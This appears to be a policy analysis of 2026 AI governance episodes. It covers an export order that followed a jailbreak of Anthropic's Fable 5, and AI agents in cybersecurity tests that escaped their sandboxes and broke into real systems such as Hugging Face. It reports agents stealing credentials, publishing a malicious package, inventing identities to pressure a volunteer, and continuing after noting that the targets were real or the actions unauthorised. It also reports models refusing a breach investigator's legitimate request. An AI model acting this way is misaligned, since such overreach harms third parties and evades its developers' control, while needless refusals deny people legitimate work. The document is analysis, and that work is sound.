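In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had taken the findings to the government first. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot simply remove them. The remedy is to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist future quantum computers.

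The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. Both were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The public communication went less smoothly. On December 2 the NSA called for an immediate move to the new standards and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the messages from government and industry seemed so mixed that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. The companies and the administration then coordinated their statements of December 5 to calm the public. But nobody identified the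 affected algorithms or explained whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. Johnson (2026) describes increasingly dire online speculation in the absence of those details in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*.

Two competitors took dangerous findings to the government, and the NSA acted on them before either company had explained them publicly. This is good evidence that voluntary cooperation can work, but it is unclear whether the order prompted the companies to come forward. They did not mention the order in their statement. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Clayton instead cited the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed on September 29.

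Cooperation was also relatively easy in this case. The companies use the same cryptography as everyone else, so they needed time to protect their own systems, and the government wanted secrecy too. A developer that discovered shortly before a launch that its model had been deceiving its staff would have much more to lose by reporting it.

Outsiders cannot check how promptly the companies reported the weaknesses, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery. The companies also used the statement to argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That may well be true, but companies facing calls to restrict such research also have an interest in the public believing it. Because the findings are secret, the public has to rely on the companies and the officials who helped decide what to disclose.

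## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, six months before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their findings on cryptography, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of new models. The department relied on export law, which the government had never before enforced against an AI model. Of everything officials have done about AI in the name of national security, this came closest to the power safety advocates wanted, the power to halt a release.

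### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public, so it had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that might help a hacker). American and British government testers had tried to defeat these safeguards before the launch. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn, cites a person close to the company who said that the government had also approved the release. Trump's order did not require this approval.

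Officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive the earlier Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab cut off the company's access soon after the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak that followed was probably not the only reason for the order.

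Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and has invested at least $13 billion in the company, found a way around Fable's safeguards within days of the launch and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading labs' models, but the government acted only against Anthropic.

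At 1 p.m. the next day, the government called Anthropic, cited a "national security threat" and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report on the text, carried in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

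The two sides disagree about what happened that afternoon. David Sacks, who still advised the White House on technology, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and another said Anthropic had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. Even if the officials are right, Anthropic had less than a day to respond.

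### How one letter created a license requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security usually controls exports through published lists of the goods, software and technology that need a license for particular countries. But it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that a particular transaction now needs a license. The requirement takes effect when the letter arrives, and the bureau doesn't have to publish it, invite comments or send the same letter to a competitor. The bureau has used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China (HSF Kramer, 2026).

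Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on items that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the 2018 power before.

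The military-intelligence rule fits the order poorly. The rule concerns a limited set of countries, but the order covered every foreign national, including Britons and Canadians, and Lutnick did not explain which intelligence uses he feared. A defender of the order could point out that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from London under a false name, but that argument would justify the same order against any model that the public can use online.

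The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. The reasoning is that an engineer who has studied a blueprint can take the knowledge home without the document. It is fairly clear what counts as releasing a blueprint, but less clear what counts as releasing a model like Fable 5, because a person who types in a question sees only the answer.

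*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, controls on its answers and controls on any use of it.

| What the government might control | Whom it would affect | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Well, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | Arguably, if an answer contains information necessary for a controlled item |
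| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, since remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export |

The order covered all use, so for ordinary customers it rested on the weakest of these grounds. The bureau itself ruled in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. The control might do harm where the law fits best, since Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

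The department's best answer is probably distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can sometimes work backward from ordinary software to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is good, but Anthropic's complaints make it hard to dismiss distillation as a theoretical risk. The order also prohibited even a single question, although distillation requires a great many.

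Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein found the authority plausible but the order "standardless". On June 18 four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying an emerging technology, and what would lead it to lift the order. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on June 23, while Anthropic chose to negotiate.

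### The dispute over the jailbreak

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. They disagree about how much this matters. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Administration officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave users the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had already argued on June 12 that the vulnerabilities were minor and previously known, and that other public models could find them too.

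The company later tested this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders supported it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, wrote that the prompts were meant for defensive work.

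Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organized an open letter opposing the order, and more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed it. In an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), he agreed that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs. But he said its real distinction was that it could search a huge program for hours, find many flaws and combine them into a complete working attack. Amazon had not claimed to get Fable to do that. Stamos said that other public models could do what Amazon did get Fable to do, and that some of them had no filter to defeat.

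His objection shows that the government was inconsistent, but it doesn't prove that the danger was small. An official could accept everything he says and conclude that GPT-5.5 needs restricting too. Officials might also have reasoned that if a friendly team could find a narrow jailbreak in a few days, a hostile team might find a broader one in a few months. Anthropic itself expects that somebody will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

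The outcome of the dispute supports Anthropic's account. The government lifted the order after the company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases. One more filter would probably not have satisfied officials who believed that anyone could use Fable's full hacking abilities. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

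The fix probably did little to keep such help from hackers. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from ordinary programmers more often.

### The letters of June 26 and June 30

Anthropic had trouble learning how to get the order lifted, partly because officials gave reasons that called for different remedies. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, which called for checks on who the users were. Sacks wanted the company to fix the jailbreak. Another official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened the defenses of its national-security agencies, which Anthropic could do little about. Officials also reportedly demanded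 safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. His new letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first. That makes sense if the danger depends on who has the model, because the department knew who was on the list.

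Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic that he cited in the letter:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models
- to inform the government of malicious activity

Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* quotes Lutnick introducing the commitments with the words "among other things", so there may be others. He reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing it and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

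Anthropic was more specific in its own announcement. It promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. It had begun drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score high if it gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find. Amazon's method, as Anthropic described it, would have scored low on at least the first of these criteria.

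Fable 5 returned on July 1. The order covered only two models, but it left Anthropic with obligations for every later model. Unlike other developers, Anthropic faces the threat of a new license requirement if it does not honor them, which makes its cooperation less voluntary than Executive Order 14409 suggests. As far as the public can tell, though, the commitments concern misuse. "Malicious activity" implies a malicious person. "Security risks" could include a model that deceives its own developer, but Anthropic's detailed promises cover only capabilities and safeguards, and do not mention tests of how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it.

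### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

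OpenAI began a preview for around 20 companies on June 26. It gave officials the companies' names, and the officials responded with feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Nobody had reported a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version had found bugs in two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI accepted the limits as the fastest route to a wide release, but said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept good tools from defenders and others.

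CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 OpenAI announced that the public release would be on July 9. When Axios reported that the administration had approved the release, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models. A week earlier, Lutnick had written on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

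Both statements can be legally accurate, because Anthropic was under an order and OpenAI had only received a request. But the request came while a competitor's best models were off the market and OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public, so it could hardly risk refusing. Conner and Ball call this kind of pressure de facto licensing.

### How people reacted

The best argument for the order is that officials had to act fast. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives an export lawyer's version of this argument: export controls have always covered intangible technology, so if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the government should stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. Safety advocates make the same precautionary argument about models that might be misaligned. It is most persuasive for a pause of a few days,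 after which a developer can reasonably expect to see the evidence.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic earlier in the year. Sacks denied any connection with that dispute, but Hegseth's reaction made it easier to see the order as punishment. Stamos thought officials had either panicked about something they did not fully understand or used it as an excuse to go after a company they disliked.

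People who wanted the government to be able to stop model releases were mostly unhappy with this use of that power. Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as Amodei had proposed that month, but through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, has supported every serious attempt to subject AI to reviewable oversight. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he complained that there had been no published threshold, technical finding, independent review or way to contest the decision. He also doubted that the order had improved safety. In a British government test, GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated multi-step attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, so the ability was no longer confined to one company's models.

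*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) also says the United States lacked proportionate remedies for problems in frontier models. For example, officials could have asked Anthropic to fix the classifier within a week while Fable 5 stayed online.

Safety advocates also had reason to worry that the order could lead other developers to decide it is safer to say less about what their models can do. Anthropic had publicized Mythos's hacking abilities more than any competitor might have, and Stamos thought it had partly brought the order on itself by doing so. If developers disclosed less, the government and others who rely on companies to report dangers would be less informed.

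Opponents of regulation disliked the order for different reasons. The R Street Institute called it the "mandatory preclearance regime" that Trump's June order had disclaimed, applied with even less process than the voluntary framework. It also doubted that the order could work, because inspectors can track chips by serial number but nothing prevented an American from asking Fable a question and forwarding the answer abroad. The institute feared that later presidents would use the same tool against any company they found inconvenient. Opponents gave similar warnings about the Defense Production Act under Biden, though his order had only required reports.

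Foreign governments and customers learned that Washington could cut them off from an American model in an evening. CEPA described anger in Europe. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model within days and advertised its borderless access. Sakana, a Japanese company, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser see these launches as responses to the order. The marketing surely was a response, but a company cannot train a new model in a few days, so most of the work must have come earlier.

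If many foreign customers switch to open-weight models, which no government can turn off, misuse could become harder to prevent. The order lasted only 18 days, and it is too early to know how many customers changed their plans because of it.

### How close the order came to safety regulation

Before the letter, officials told Anthropic to fix a defect in Fable 5 or take it off the market, which would have been quite a normal demand from a safety regulator. They acted before anyone had shown that the model had caused harm, and Anthropic had to satisfy them before it could sell the model again. In that sense the order was a precautionary rule. The remedy was also general, since the new classifier blocks Americans as well as foreigners.

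But a safety regulator would also have told the company what standard the product had failed to meet. Stamos compared the order with the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground a Boeing aircraft. When the agency grounds a plane, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get it flying again, because the agency has detailed written rules. Anthropic received a call, a letter without technical details, and different explanations from several officials. GPT-5.5, which could do the same things as the jailbroken Fable 5, stayed on sale throughout.

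The order also defined the danger by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship, it could have kept selling Fable 5 unchanged to every American, including criminals who knew of the jailbreak. An official who considered the model itself unsafe would not have wanted those sales to continue.

Export control would be even less suitable for a misaligned model. Suppose testers found that a new model was secretly sabotaging its developer's research. The Commerce Department could send another letter, and the developer might again withdraw the model from the market. But the developer's American employees could legally keep using the model inside the lab, where the sabotage was happening. The department would also have to justify the order by citing a risk of foreign military use, which would have little to do with the problem.

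Even the power to halt a release may not last. The June order removed Fable 5 from the American market only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer that can check these reliably could obey a similar order by blocking foreign nationals while keeping the model on sale in the United States.

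## Enforcement after harm: the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

On July 21, 2026, three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its export order on Anthropic's models, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, the AI hosting company. The models were running as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Within two weeks, Anthropic and the British government had reported similar incidents. No foreign state or criminal group took part in any of them, so measures designed to counter adversaries had no obvious target. The authorities had to rely on enforcement after the fact, which many opponents of precautionary rules consider the right way to deal with misalignment.

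### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards, as testers usually do, and intended to keep them offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the two models involved, but an unreleased research model of similar size did most of the damage. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers online, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find them.

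The agents reached the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face on July 11. By July 13, according to OpenAI's August technical report, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and taken credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. They had also misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies. Agents kept attacking OpenAI's own research systems until July 19.

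Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed it to an autonomous agent system that had left more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not know whose system it was. It found no tampering with its public models and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI received an alert about its own network on July 19 and connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, when the two companies realized they were tracing the same stolen credentials.

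OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5 responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. The responders closed the security holes they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and the next day agents reached the internet again by a different route.

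Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the independent reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at July 7 to 13. That left out the warnings from May and June, which matter most in judging whether OpenAI was careless.

### Incidents in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three break-ins, all in exercises involving an outside testing company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that the same kind of mistake at Irregular had let OpenAI models into a real website.

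Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had allowed agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between July 25 and 28. Each of these tests was a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional target.

| Tester | Model | What it did to real systems | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | Claude Opus 4.7 | Took a company's credentials and reached several hundred rows of its data | Anthropic, in its review |
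| Anthropic and Irregular | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, and took a security company's credentials | Anthropic, in its review |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Anthropic, in its review |
| Irregular | OpenAI models | Broke into a website with the same name as the fictional target | Irregular |
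| AISI | Mythos 5 (17 actions), GPT-5.6 Sol (2) | Tried to get malicious code into a public software project; AISI found no resulting harm | AISI's security team |

The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April, and the company found all of them on July 24. By the end of the month it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that the targets were real and continued. Mythos 5 noted in its written reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped. In the British test, a Mythos 5 agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer on a software project into approving its code, but the volunteer refused.

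The British incident began less than four weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Mythos 5. The filter Anthropic had built to satisfy the department was no use against an agent that went too far on its own in a test with such filters switched off.

### Bad test design or misalignment

Not everyone accepts that these models misbehaved. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said of the agent that "it's not gone rogue" and had basically cheated at its assigned task (Stokel-Walker, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. But Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, said after reading AISI's prompts in the British case that the AI's actions were "definitely beyond the scope of the assignment" (Schneier on Security, *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation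 of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Woodward is right that the agents were trying to finish their assigned task. But OpenAI did not intend them to break into another company to do it, and some of them seem to have realized this. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but carried on. OpenAI calls the actions misaligned. Anthropic's explanation is more convincing for its own cases, because its models had been told that nothing they could reach was real. It is weaker for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing a real target.

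Few of the measures aimed at adversaries could have prevented any of the break-ins. Chip controls, staff vetting and a review before release would not have stopped the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, though tighter isolation and monitoring might have.

Safeguards against misuse hindered Hugging Face, the victim, when it tried to analyze the attack. Leading commercial models refused to help because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

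### What the White House, Congress and prosecutors can do

The White House responded mainly with requests. The voluntary White House Accord of September 29 resembled what the companies were already doing, according to Walker (2026) in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. In October, the Super Intelligence Force demanded incident reports in response to a separate dispute over Anthropic's use of government systems. A president can cancel contracts or use existing powers such as export law at any time, but he cannot fine a company for failing to report an incident unless a statute requires reporting. The demand therefore gets much of its force from what else the government might do to a company that ignores it.

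Congress can subpoena documents and witnesses whenever it is considering legislation, without suspecting anyone of an offense. It cannot convict or fine a developer, and the Constitution forbids it to make past conduct a crime. The bills members drafted in response to the break-ins would mostly affect later incidents.

Prosecutors have the strongest powers. They can obtain documents through a grand jury, search a company's premises with probable cause, and seek prison sentences. But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written for human hackers. Its central offenses require a person to have knowingly or intentionally entered or damaged a computer without authorization. An AI model is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant. A company can be prosecuted, but normally only on the basis of the acts and intentions of the people who work for it.

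OpenAI's published account contains no sign that any employee meant to attack Hugging Face. The staff who let the test continue on June 27 knew that agents were misusing a service on OpenAI's own network, but that does not mean they knew the agents would break into someone else's. A prosecutor would have a better case against a developer that repeated the test after July with the same weaknesses, especially if managers had deliberately avoided finding out what their agents were doing. Even so, the statute's main offenses require intent or knowledge, so carelessness about what a model might do would not be enough.

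### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. By statute, a practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The words "likely to cause" allow the commission to act before anyone is hurt.

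The FTC's inquiry into AI companies began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Walker reports that it started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas that can compel documents, written answers and testimony before any lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked about security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026).

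*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". On October 26 the Federal Trade Commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. If a company refuses such a demand, the commission can ask a federal court to enforce it.

These demands cover incidents inside a lab, including those involving models that nobody outside has used, which is an advantage over a review tied to release. The commission's power to act on the answers is more limited. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It can order the company to stop, or ask a court to do so, and the company can be fined if it breaks the order.

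Most cases end in a settlement. In earlier data-security cases, companies agreed to set up security programs and let outsiders assess them for up to 20 years. A similar settlement with an AI developer would be close to safety regulation, though the commission would write it for a single company. Anthropic seems to expect something like this. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the company warned investors of significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

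Deception and unfairness claims still fit these break-ins awkwardly. Deception is easiest to prove if a developer told customers that its tests were secure when they were not, and harder to prove if it promised nothing. Unfairness requires injury to consumers, and the direct victims here were mostly companies. Hugging Face's users might count if the stolen credentials put their data at risk.

The FTC is also slow compared with AI developers, who now release new models every few months. Claims Journal (2025) reported in September that the FTC had been investigating since 2023 whether ChatGPT broke consumer protection law. The FTC's market studies, which need no suspicion of wrongdoing, can take years too. In January 2024 it ordered Anthropic, OpenAI and three larger companies to supply information for a study of AI partnerships.

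The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies of frightening Americans so that politicians will build a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. But he is investigating the leading companies, which is consistent if he opposes permits and wants existing law enforced. He also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which tells companies to report their incidents immediately. Because his commission may sue them over what they report, their lawyers have a reason to say as little as possible.

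### How liability treats an act nobody ordered

An employer is normally liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if nobody ordered it. The law does not treat software as an employee, so a court would ask what OpenAI's own people did. A victim would usually sue for negligence, claiming that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused a kind of damage it could have foreseen, even if it could not have foreseen the exact method.

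OpenAI would be in a weak position to argue that the break-ins were unforeseeable. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and take over an internal service by early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports OpenAI's finding that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behavior. An act that nobody ordered can therefore be traced to decisions people made, such as what to reward in training and whether to resume a test.

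A victim could still lose for other reasons. Many American courts do not allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, which might include the cost of investigating an intrusion and replacing credentials. The federal hacking law lets victims sue only over violations of the statute, and it excludes claims for negligently designed software. Product liability generally covers products that a company has put on the market, which OpenAI had not done with its research model. Under strict liability, people who use explosives pay for the damage however careful they were, but it is unsettled whether a court would treat testing AI agents the same way.

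In Anthropic's cases, a court might also have to divide the blame between Anthropic and Irregular. Irregular's test environment had internet access that neither company knew about, and neither was watching the tests closely enough to notice. Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a good attitude but not an admission of legal liability.

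Someone other than the victim can sue. In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, calling the company's conduct an unfair business practice that threatened serious harm to the public.

### The case for waiting

The best argument for after-the-fact enforcement is that a court in 2026 can look at what the agents did, while a regulator writing rules in 2025 would have had to predict that agents in separate tests would leave each other notes and join forces. Expertise would not necessarily have solved that problem. AISI exists to anticipate dangers like these, but it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

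Liability also suits misalignment better than misuse in one respect, which is that damages are easier to collect. Dean Ball's joke about suing Al-Qaeda was about how hard it is to make a terrorist pay for a pandemic. When a developer's own agent does the damage, the defendant is a wealthy company that is easy to find.

The companies learned from the break-ins. OpenAI shut down the research model, tightened its test environments and put more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. In September, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results in safety tests. No regulator had ordered these steps, and the damage at Hugging Face was probably small compared with what the companies spent on their response.

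Fear of liability probably was not the main cause, though. The companies published their findings voluntarily, and Anthropic credits a "blameless postmortem culture", in which engineers report mistakes without fear of punishment, whereas lawsuits punish mistakes. According to OpenAI's report, its key partners in the response included outside lawyers and experts retained to assist them. Companies often use this arrangement to keep findings confidential in case of a lawsuit. If OpenAI has to pay heavily because of its 37-page report, the next company's lawyers may advise against writing one.

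Learning from incidents also assumes that fixing one problem prevents the next. After the July 5 compromise, OpenAI closed the routes it had found, but its agents found another within three days.

### Hidden and irreversible harm

Enforcement works well enough when the harm is small and visible. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and could replace its credentials. Investigators had records showing who was responsible, and OpenAI could easily afford to pay.

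Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, and some of the break-ins had gone undetected for up to three months. If Anthropic had not searched its own records, they might never have learned that they had a reason to sue, or whom to sue. A model that secretly sabotaged its developer's research would be an even harder case, because there might be no outside victim until the flawed research had produced another model. Liability gives such a developer little reason to look for sabotage and may even discourage it from looking.

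Money is also a poor remedy for harm that nobody can undo. A court can award damages for deaths, but it cannot recall a model that has copied itself onto computers around the world. Judges can sometimes intervene before harm occurs. In September, Walker reports, Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction against OpenAI, arguing that its safeguards were too weak. Such an injunction is in effect a precautionary rule for one defendant. The judge has to assess a danger that has not yet materialized, usually with less technical help than a regulator would have.

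### Harm too large for a company to pay for

American judges sometimes decide whether a defendant was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If *P* is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of an accident and *L* is the loss from the accident, leaving it out is careless when

B < P × L.

A company that cares only about money makes a different calculation. It cannot pay out more than its assets, *A*, and it pays only if someone discovers what happened, which has probability *D*. The precaution saves the company money only when

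B < P × D × (the smaller of L and A).

Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion. A $500,000 improvement to its test environment would cut the yearly chance of a $20 million break-in from 10 percent to 5 percent. A $200 million program would cut the yearly chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

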